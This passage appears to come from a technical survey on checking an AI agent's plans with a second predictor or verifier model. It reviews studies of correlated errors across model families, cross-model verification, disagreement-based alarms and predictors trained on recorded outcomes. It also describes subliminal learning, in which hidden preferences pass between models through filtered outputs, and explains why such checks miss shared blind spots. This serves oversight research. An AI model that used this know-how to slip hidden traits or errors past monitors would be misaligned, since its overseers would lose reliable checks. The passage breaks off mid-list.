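Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models, built on base models from different developers, score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama scored words about individual achievement and "freedom" relatively higher. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama models assigned to these words before reward-model training.

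Christian and colleagues then trained reward models on small Gemma and Llama models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed only during the first third of training. Roughly 100,000 or more pairs from another dataset largely removed it, but did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Gemma or Llama. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 examples still differed strikingly, but the training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its biases too.

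This extends the seed experiment by showing that what a model learns in pretraining can survive a good deal of identical fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes the planner's base model into a predictor shouldn't assume that a few thousand examples will replace what the base model learned. But the study measured values in one-word answers, and a false belief about a backup job might be easier to correct than a value. It also did not test whether one reward model catches another's errors.

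### Predictors trained on the planner's outputs

Training data can create shared errors even when two models start from different bases. Forecasts the planner has already written would be an easy source of training examples for a predictor. If the planner wrote in one of them that the archive will keep the old data, the predictor can learn that claim directly, whatever its base model. The developer could remove examples about backups from the training set, but research on subliminal learning suggests that this might not be enough if the two models are closely related.

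Cloud and colleagues introduced subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any output that contains something other than numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
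4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat", although it has seen only numbers. Cloud and colleagues reported that the effect required the teacher and student to share a base model. Their theoretical explanation is that training a student to imitate the outputs of a teacher that started from the same weights moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

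Researchers have disputed how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the student's weights, and often disappeared when they changed the standing instructions between training and testing. They concluded that it was a fragile artifact of LoRA, a common way to train an adapter. An adapter's rank limits how many directions it can change the model in, and the effect was strongest at middle ranks.

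*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traced the pattern across ranks to using one learning rate for every rank. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, the smallest adapters picked up the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest possible adapter named cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights fine-tuned. With 500,000 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly. A predictor that shares the planner's backbone and has its own small adapter takes little extra compute, but this is also the design in which hidden preferences spread most easily.

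*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) distinguished between different meanings of "the same base model". The study used 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of small open models. Some versions shared their starting weights, some saw the pretraining data in the same order, and some shared neither. Tang and colleagues compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The last column below covers only students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control did.

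| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore doesn't strictly require a shared base, but it was usually tiny without one. The last row resembles the different-seed condition in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, where both the starting weights and the data sample changed. In both cases, pretraining separately on the same kind of data removed much of what the two models would otherwise have shared.

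Models can still be close relatives in this sense after different fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to a direction in the model's internal activity that stands in for the teacher's instruction. The study compared two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, one fine-tuned to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. For the ten traits tested, a direction taken from one model also helped explain the other's outputs, though less for numbers than for ordinary text. Directions did not carry over between model families.

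Skills can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned from the outputs of a teacher that was better at counting letters in words. The student's accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points in one version of the experiment and by 32.5 in another, where it reached 59.8%. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%. It could learn the task, since direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%. So a predictor that learns from its planner's outputs may also become more capable, which is an advantage if the outside alternative is much weaker.

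A different base model gives less protection when the developer trains the predictor on the planner's probabilities as well as its text. Tang and colleagues tested a method in which the student writes a passage, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and the student adjusts its own probabilities to match. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a base model did not consistently increase the transfer. Much of the signal was easier to see than in the number experiments, because the teacher raised the probability of words such as "bear" even where the text never mentioned one. Removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced the transfer.

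These experiments concern favourite animals and simple skills, and they don't test false beliefs about what an action will do. But they suggest that a developer could choose a different base model to make the predictor more independent, then lose some of that independence during training. If the predictor learns to match the storage agent's probabilities, it may start predicting a full archive even though no training passage mentions one.

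## Predictors from other model families

A developer who wants a predictor that makes different mistakes from the planner can use another company's model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that pretraining reward models separately, with different random seeds, was enough to make them less likely to repeat each other's mistakes, so a separately designed model could plausibly share even fewer of the planner's. But companies train on much of the same web text and borrow each other's methods, and their models share many mistakes.

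### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers recorded by two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions, and a Hugging Face leaderboard supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where it would give 13%.

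Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs agreed most. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, where many architectures are secret, being from the same company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models did, compared with 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

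Two companies may offer the same model under different names. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both failed on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A developer can discover such a pair only by comparing the models' answers.

These figures are not conditional miss rates. Suppose a predictor checks a planner's answer by working out its own and comparing the two. It passes a wrong answer only if it also fails on that question and makes the same mistake:

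m = P(predictor errs | planner errs) × P(same wrong answer | both err)

If the predictor fails on half of the planner's errors and agrees with the planner on 60% of those, it misses 30% of the planner's errors. A more capable predictor might fail on only 30% and agree on 75% of those, so it would miss 22.5%. More accurate models can therefore be better checkers even when they agree more often, but a developer gains less from the extra capability than the accuracy scores suggest.

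Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether free-text answers from 39 models were right, without showing the judges the correct answers. They used CAPA to measure the similarity between each judge and each model it judged on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

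Models similar to the judge might score well simply because they are more accurate. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was smaller but remained significant for every judge, at 0.35 to 0.65. The scores combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show what share of wrong answers each judge passed. They do show that a judge can also favour another company's model that makes similar mistakes, so excluding the judge's own family isn't enough to prevent this.

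Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. On both benchmarks, the more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. These are older models, and the trend may not have continued at the same rate, but it suggests that the planners whose mistakes are hardest for people to spot may also be the ones whose mistakes other companies' best models are most likely to share.

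### Wrong labels and tempting options

Some of this overlap could come from wrong labels in the benchmarks. If two models both give the true answer to a mislabeled question, the benchmark counts a shared mistake. The effect is largest for strong models. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and both models answer those questions correctly. The wrong labels then account for 7.5% of the recorded errors of a model with a measured error rate of 40%, but 30% of those of a model with a measured error rate of 10%. Recorded errors would therefore converge as models improved, even if real errors did not.

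Wrong reference answers can make models appear to share errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the average error that the models shared on a question by only about 5%. But these models made many real mistakes, and wrong reference answers could account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes of models that rarely fail.

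Tempting wrong options, which can inflate CAPA, could also explain some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared models' choices with those of human test takers on 502 reading questions. The models' responses identified the wrong option that people chose most often on 54% of the questions, compared with 35% by chance.

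The choice of baseline can also exaggerate how much models converge on the same wrong answers. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning in three languages, gave 14 models questions that each had three wrong options. Depending on the language, between 53% and 65% of the wrong answers went to the most popular wrong option for that question, which the study compares with a baseline of 33%. But the most popular option gets more than a third of the wrong answers on average even by chance. If five models choose at random among three wrong options, the most popular one receives an average of 56% of their answers.

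Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, built a test that allows for both hard questions and tempting options. To judge whether models i and j fail together unusually often, they first measure a question's difficulty d as the share of the other models that fail on it. They then estimate how often each of the two models fails at that difficulty, and calculate the excess:

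excess = YᵢYⱼ − pᵢ(d) × pⱼ(d)

YᵢYⱼ is 1 if both models fail on the question and 0 otherwise. The product pᵢ(d) × pⱼ(d) is the probability that both would fail if their errors were otherwise unrelated. The test averages the excess of YᵢYⱼ over this product across all questions, giving more weight to easy ones, where a joint failure is more surprising.

For questions on which both models fail, the test also calculates how often they would choose the same wrong option by chance. If πₖ is the share of the other models' wrong answers that went to option k, this probability is:

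c = Σₖ πₖ²

When the other models' wrong answers are split 70%, 20% and 10% among three options, the chance c that two wrong answers drawn independently will match is 54%. If most Helm questions had one wrong option this popular, that would account for most of the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found.

Kuai and colleagues applied the test to 18 models from six families and still found significant excess overlap. Judges also tended to approve too many answers from models they overlapped with more (the correlation was about 0.5). This is good evidence that some pairs of models are more alike than the questions alone can explain. But the baseline comes from other models' errors, so a misconception common to all 18 would count as a hard question or a tempting option.

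### Forecasts that share an outcome

A study of actual forecasts seems more relevant than one of multiple-choice answers, which are a poor stand-in for predicting what an action will do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with outcomes already known. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concluded that the models worked as "a single oracle with noise".

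But some of this correlation would arise between any two forecasters:

e₁ = p₁ − o

e₂ = p₂ − o

Two forecasters' errors on a question both include its outcome o, so the errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are not. Suppose half of the questions resolve to yes, and two forecasters who know nothing about them write down unrelated probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25, and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

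Skill lowers this correlation but doesn't remove it. A Brier score is the average squared error of a set of probabilities, and the three models scored 0.16 to 0.18. Take two well-calibrated forecasters, for whom events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and suppose each has a Brier score of 0.18. Suppose also that their forecasts are unrelated among questions with the same outcome. Their errors then correlate at:

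Brier score / variance of o = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

The models' correlations are only slightly higher than the benchmark of 0.72, which is rough because all three models overestimated the chance of yes and the share of questions that resolved to yes may not have been half. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors correlate at 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research, but the errors of people who answered these same questions would also be measured against the same outcomes. A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved to yes and questions that resolved to no.

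The Fermi study has a related problem, because each model's error is its distance from the same true value. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which skewed their estimates towards about a million. This shared trend alone makes their errors correlate, so Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it and limited the influence of extreme questions. The correlation between two models' average errors then fell from 0.83 to between 0.60 and 0.69. Tempting options can't explain the remaining correlation, since the questions weren't multiple choice, but confusing wording might explain some of it. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families, so on these questions switching to another family would have added little independence.

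### Why models converge

The most obvious cause of errors shared across model families is that developers collect much of their training text from the same public web. If a false claim is common there, models from several companies can learn it independently. Someone could deliberately plant a falsehood on many pages, but honest errors and lopsided coverage can spread in the same way.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek on the same 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 questions. They were much more likely to wrongly answer that a script had a feature than that it lacked one, and 44% of the shared errors concerned whether a script had a religious use.

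When models all get a yes-or-no question wrong, they necessarily give the same answer, so the surprising part is how often all four failed together. If their errors were independent and equally frequent, each model would have to miss 49% of the questions to produce 172 joint failures. But obscure scripts are hard for every model, which would by itself produce many joint failures. The answer key also comes from Fukui's own database, and whether a script counts as religious can depend on the definition. Still, the errors consistently go in the same direction, which suggests a common source. Fukui attributes this to the text that all four models were trained on.

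Training on other models' outputs is another likely cause. Developers often use text from a strong model to teach a new one to follow instructions. Kuai and colleagues cite research in which models trained on such text kept recognizable traces of the model that wrote it. A predictor from another company could therefore have picked up some of the planner's habits, or both could have learned from the same third model. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers so that copying within a company wouldn't distort their results, but this doesn't rule out copying between companies.

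Developers also use similar methods after pretraining. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes converged more strongly among instruction-tuned models, which fits the idea that this stage makes models more alike. Their preliminary analysis suggests that changing the architecture may do little to prevent this convergence. These comparisons don't isolate a single cause, because the models differ in many ways.

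### Verification across families

Despite this overlap, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that models from another family were generally the more useful checkers. They used 37 open models and nine sets of problems, which ranged from Sudoku and school mathematics to specialist science. One model, the solver, answered a problem, and another, the verifier, judged the answer without seeing the correct one. If the verifier rejected an answer, the solver could try again. With enough attempts, the share of accepted answers that are correct approaches the verifier's precision. Lu and colleagues therefore define verifier gain as the improvement over the solver alone:

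gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision depends on three rates. If a is the solver's accuracy, t the share of its right answers that the verifier accepts, and m the share of its wrong answers that the verifier accepts, then:

precision = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × m)

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers. If the verifier also accepts 70% of the wrong answers (a miss rate m of 70%), then 66% of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 6 points over the solver alone. Cutting m to 40% raises the gain to 17 points. In trials with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

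Models gained the least from checking their own answers, somewhat more when another model in the same family checked them, and the most when a model from a different family did. This pattern was clearest for recent models trained to reason at length. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when the solver's written solutions resembled their own.

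Lapses may explain part of the difference. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1 or 2% of those from older families. A model that has already checked its work has probably corrected many of its lapses, so the errors that remain are more likely to be blind spots.

Lu and colleagues' comparison leaves the benefit of independence uncertain for two reasons. They counted a base model and its fine-tuned version as different families, so a check could count as cross-family even when the models shared all their pretraining. They also averaged over every solver in each category. A strong verifier's own answers leave little room for improvement, while the solvers from other families include much weaker models that make more obvious mistakes. Some of the cross-family gain may therefore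 come from differences in capability rather than from independence.

The gains were largest for logic and mathematics and smallest for questions that depend on factual knowledge. A Sudoku solution is easy to check even for someone who couldn't have found it, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. This matters for plan checks because an agent's most dangerous mistakes are often about facts. Repeated attempts also give harmful plans more chances to pass, so a developer should limit the attempts and then ask a person.

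### A different checker or a better one

*PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how well different checkers detect wrong answers to questions about medical images. Its method asks the checker several questions about the image and the proposed answer, chosen to suit the type of original question, and combines the results into a risk score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, and guessing would give 0.5. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 checked the answers of four models, the AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.726 when each of the four checked its own.

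The higher figure may be due to GPT-5.4's skill at checking rather than its independence. GPT-5.4 was better than the other three models in the study at checking every model's answers, including its own. The table shows how well each model did.

| Checker | AUROC on its own answers | AUROC on all four models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.801 | 0.821 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.645 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.642 | 0.712 |
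| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.648 | 0.689 |

If GPT-5.4 were the planner, replacing its own check with one by any of these other models would make the results worse. Within each row, where the checker's capability is fixed, the three weaker checkers scored 4 to 9 points higher out of 100 on the whole set than on their own answers, which suggests that independence helps. The two columns cover different answers, however, so differences in how easy each model's errors are to detect could also contribute.

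Zhou and colleagues also describe an error shared by several companies' models. Asked which hemisphere looked abnormal in a brain scan, three of the four models answered "right", although the lesion was on the patient's left. They had read the sides of the image as the patient's sides, but radiologists view scans as if facing the patient. Asking again would produce the same mistake. The method caught the mistake by having the checker describe what was visible without using the question's terms, then comparing that description with the answer.

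Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) used a task closer to plan review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Claude and three outside models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash) then looked for the 150 errors in new sessions. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 errors, or 56.7%, while two Claude reviews found 64, or 42.7%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.7 to 22 percentage points.

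Again, the reviewer from another family was also the stronger one. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews. A fairer test of independence compares two GPT-5.4 reviews with one review from each model. The two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference of 4 points that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work, so being from a different family didn't make up for its lower capability.

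Other details in Song's data suggest that the outside models' misses are partly independent of Claude's. One Claude review found 56 errors. Of the errors it missed, a second Claude review found 8 and the GPT-5.4 review found 29. On the tutorials, every outside model, even Flash, scored higher than every form of Claude review. But the misses still overlapped, since GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors and 69% of those that Claude had missed.

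The records behind these figures are weak. The Claude reviews come from an earlier study, and Song has only transcriptions of them, not the raw model outputs. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The three remaining Claude runs are unverified and varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. The headline figure uses the best run. A program scored the findings by comparing them with Korean descriptions of the errors, and it may have undercounted Claude's correct findings because many of Claude's reviews were in English.

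Planted errors also differ from a planner's own. Claude knew what was wrong when it inserted them, so they don't result from its false beliefs. A Claude reviewer that misses one probably knew enough to catch it, so the experiment provides little evidence about blind spots, where a model from another family should help most.

Capability also outweighed diversity in the Fermi study. Averaging the answers of five different models with similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the best single model. Kim and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a simulated job market where companies ranked applicants with language models. The newest models from five developers led to better hiring than randomly selected models, even though the newest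 models agreed with each other more.

### Disagreement as an alarm

So far the second model has judged answers outright, but developers can also use it just to decide when a person should look. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap way to do this. A verifier reads the first model's answer without writing anything, and the system records how surprising it finds each token:

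CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p_v(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the question, yₜ is the t-th of the answer's T tokens, and p_v is the probability the verifier gives that token. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) is 1 if the verifier gives every token a probability of 1, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1.

The method targets confident errors, which the first model's own uncertainty can't reveal. Gorbett and Jana used seven small models with up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, CMP had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty. Asking the verifier directly whether the answer was correct gave only about 0.52. Having the verifier write its own answer and checking whether the two answers matched did at least as well as CMP on every test, but took more computation.

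On MMLU, CMP worked about as well when the two models were similarly accurate as when the verifier was much stronger, so independence seems to have mattered more than capability. On TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without answer options, CMP detected mistakes better the more the verifier outperformed the first model. The verifier must have learned the right fact, or at least be uncertain about the wrong one, and a model of the same size from another family may have the same gaps in its knowledge. With one pair of equally accurate models, CMP did worse than chance on TriviaQA (0.42) while the first model's own uncertainty did well (0.85), which is a reason for developers to keep that signal as well.

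Disagreements between the models also take people time to review. Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, 50 of them harmful, and forecasts the results of each. A predictor from another family contradicts the forecasts for 30 of the harmful plans and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. People then have to review 125 plans, about a quarter of which are harmful. Of the 875 plans on which the models agree, 20 are harmful. That is 2.3%, compared with 5% of all plans, which is a useful reduction but leaves these plans much less safe than people might expect after two independent approvals.

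Some false alarms come from gaps in the outside model's knowledge. Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to the reviewer's own training. In most of these, the reviewer said that a feature or tool did not exist, typically one specific to Claude, which had written the material. An outside predictor could likewise object to a valid command because it has never encountered the current version of a program.

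The disagreements the system can detect also depend on which outputs it compares. For the snapshot plan, two models might both write "approve" even though one is certain that the archive holds the old data and the other only assumes it. Asking each model to forecast how many copies will remain and where, and to give its evidence, could expose the difference. But if both rely on the outdated page, their forecasts will match and the system won't flag the error, however different their training was.

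## Predictors that learn from recorded outcomes or run a simulator

A predictor needn't rely on the documentation page if it has learned from the outcomes of earlier actions or can try the proposed action on a copy of the system. In either case, it can use facts that no language model learned in pretraining. Its base model may then matter less than where the records or the copy came from.

### Training on transition data

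Developers collect transition data by letting an agent work in an environment and saving each state, action and result. They arrange every log as a conversation in which the agent's actions alternate with the environment's responses, and then fine-tune a language model to write the responses. The training lowers this loss:

L(φ) = −Σₜ log p_φ(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, … , sₜ, aₜ)

Here φ stands for the model's weights, and p_φ is the probability the model gives to the response the environment returned. If a log records a failed restore from the archive and the model gave that error a probability of 1%, the record adds 4.6 to the loss. It would add only 0.1 if the model had given the error a probability of 90%. The correct answer comes from the environment, so no model has to know it beforehand. Training on forecasts written by the planner would instead pass on the planner's false beliefs and perhaps,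 as the subliminal learning experiments suggest, other traits.

The developer also has to choose what the model should predict. Most of a web page stays the same after a click, so Chae and colleagues trained their predictor on the changes alone. A program listed which parts of the page had appeared, disappeared or changed, and a language model turned the list into a short description. In the 200-task test, this predictor raised the success rate from 18.0% without forecasts to 22.0%, but a version trained to predict whole pages lowered it to 14.5%.

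*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate such training can make a small model. OpenAI's GPT-4o made 40,000 attempts at tasks in each of three text games and 70,000 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The games were ALFWorld, SciWorld (simple science experiments) and TextWorld. The researchers kept both failed and successful attempts, and added 160,000 public records of software tool calls from StableToolBench. They then fine-tuned one model from Alibaba and one from Meta. The table gives the percentage of responses that each model predicted exactly. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were not fine-tuned and saw three examples in their prompts.

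| Environment | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 67.1 | 77.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| SciWorld | 49.4 | 73.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 44.3 | 49.1 | 70.6 | 70.5 |
| WebShop | 65.9 | 56.7 | 79.1 | 77.2 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 49.3 |

Exact matching marks a correct prediction wrong if it is worded differently, so the table overstates how much more accurately the fine-tuned models predicted outcomes. GPT-5 may have been right about some tools in StableToolBench even though it scored zero. Its ALFWorld score rose from 35% to 67% with three examples, from which it probably learned more about the game's phrasing than about how the game works.

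For ALFWorld and SciWorld, Li and colleagues gave the predictors a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The 99.9% score therefore measures how well a model applies the rules when it already has the relevant facts. An equivalent predictor for the snapshot plan would start with a listing of the archive.

### How much the base model still matters

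The two fine-tuned models have different bases, yet their scores are within two percentage points of each other in every environment. This suggests that with enough records, the data matter more than the base model. TextWorld and StableToolBench are better evidence for this than environments where scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference. But the inference rests on accuracy scores, and Li and colleagues did not report whether the two models failed on the same cases.

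If the inference is right, a developer could fine-tune the planner's own base model into an accurate predictor. Using a different base model would then add less independence than the developer might hope, because two predictors trained on the same records may share any errors that those records don't correct.

Pretraining still helps, at least when records are scarce. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, trained predictors on human games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders that all take effect together. Given every player's orders, a fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted the exact next board 59.7% of the time. A model with the same architecture and training records but random starting weights did so 32.0% of the time.

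*Qwen-AgentWorld* compares models that share a base. It trained two Qwen models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites and phones. A separate AI model compared their forecasts with the real results and scored them from 0 to 100. Training raised the average score from 47.7 to 56.4 for the model with 35 billion parameters and from 54.7 to 58.7 for the one with 397 billion. The smaller model with this training scored higher than the larger one without this training. The training data also included specialist texts on subjects such as law and medicine, which may account for some of the gain.

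The gain was uneven. The larger model got no better at predicting the responses of general software tools (68.3 before training and 68.2 after). Every model tested did worst at predicting web search results, where the top score was 37.8, because a predictor can't work out from general rules what is on the web today. Factual accuracy improved more than any other aspect during the last stage of training but still had the lowest score.

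The scoring rules also limit how far these numbers apply to a safety check. The judge required an exact match for anything the action determined, such as the result of a calculation. For files that existed beforehand, it required only the right format and plausible contents, since a simulator has no access to the details. This is reasonable for a practice environment, but it can accept a plausible file listing for an archive that is actually empty, which is the kind of mistake a safety check has to avoid.

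### Checking a purchase before it is final

Li and colleagues also used a trained predictor to check an irreversible action. In WebShop, checking out ends the attempt, even if the agent has chosen the wrong product. Before each checkout, the predictor forecast the result. The agent checked out only if the predictor forecast success, and otherwise kept shopping. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed at each limit on the number of checks.

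| Agent | No checks | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

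Every agent did better with the check, although the gains for the strongest two are small and could partly be chance. Even GPT-4o, which had gathered the predictor's data, gained up to 7.3 points. More checks did not always help. Li and colleagues think repeated rejections lead an agent into unusual situations where the forecasts are less reliable.

These success rates don't show how many wrong purchases the predictor stopped or how many right ones it delayed, so they don't give a conditional miss rate. The test also lacks a control in which the agent gets a second chance before paying but sees no prediction. In Chen and Chen's household games, notes without any prediction produced most of the gain that forecasts seemed to bring, and a second chance alone could have had a similar effect here.

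### Where the records run out

A trained predictor is most reliable for situations that resemble its records. Li and colleagues tested whether the predictor stayed accurate over a whole task by having agents complete tasks inside it and then replaying their actions in the real environment. With the Qwen-based predictor, the replayed actions succeeded 91 to 96% as often as the agents' ordinary attempts in the three text games, but only 67% as often in WebShop, where the predictor could not predict which products a search would return. When the simulation started from real search results, the figure for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

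Chae and colleagues found the same weakness on websites. Of the 50 wrong forecasts they examined, 42% contained things that shouldn't have been there, such as products the shop didn't sell. Another 26% came from misunderstanding how part of a page worked, such as expecting a search to succeed when the agent hadn't cleared the old text from the search box. More records of the same kind could correct errors about how a page works, because search boxes work the same way every time, but they help less with a shop's stock, which changes.

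A predictor's training data also depends on which agent gathers it. In SciWorld, Li and colleagues trained one predictor on 4,000 attempts by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 attempts by each of four agents. They tested both with four other agents that had contributed no data. For GPT-4o-mini, one of the new agents, replayed actions succeeded 49% as often as ordinary attempts with the first predictor and 81% as often with the second. The researchers concluded that varied data is crucial, but the gain was small in absolute terms, from 6.2% of tasks to 10.3%, because GPT-4o-mini completed few tasks. Across all four new agents, replayed actions succeeded in 33.3% of tasks with the first predictor and 33.7% with the second.

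Records gathered by the planner can still be useful. Chae and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to collect 14,000 records, and a predictor trained on them improved GPT-4o-mini's own choices. But the trained predictor was a Llama model and the untrained predictor they compared it with was GPT-4o-mini, so the change of base model could explain part of the improvement.

The planner's records won't include actions it always avoids or never considers. The outcomes of such actions are normally unknown, but in Diplomacy a program can compute the outcome of any set of orders. Ni and colleagues replaced one player's orders and had the predictors forecast the new outcome. When the replacement made no difference to the board, their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model still forecast a difference 60% of the time. This fell to 29% when the model was also given the other players' orders. Without those orders,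 the model has to predict them too, and its predictions may differ between versions of the plan. Forecasts about a company's database could go wrong in the same way if colleagues or scheduled jobs also change it.

Ni and colleagues also used the predictor to choose among candidate actions. When it lacked the other players' orders, giving it more candidates raised the forecast gain of the chosen action but not the real gain. This is the selection effect again, but now the predictor's own errors affect which plan is chosen. A developer who uses a predictor to pick a plan therefore can't treat its forecast for that plan as an independent check.

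Cleaning the data can leave further gaps. Qwen-AgentWorld skipped parts of logs where an agent repeatedly received garbled output and tried again. In logs from websites, phones and desktops, it also removed steps after which nothing had changed, because most came from slow systems and would have taught the model to copy the previous screen. A predictor meant as a safety check might need some of those records to learn to recognize when an action will fail or do nothing.

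### Rules that override the model

A developer can also turn recorded outcomes into rules that a program enforces. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, did this without fine-tuning the model:

1. A language model forecasts whether an action will succeed. The agent acts, and the system records what happened.
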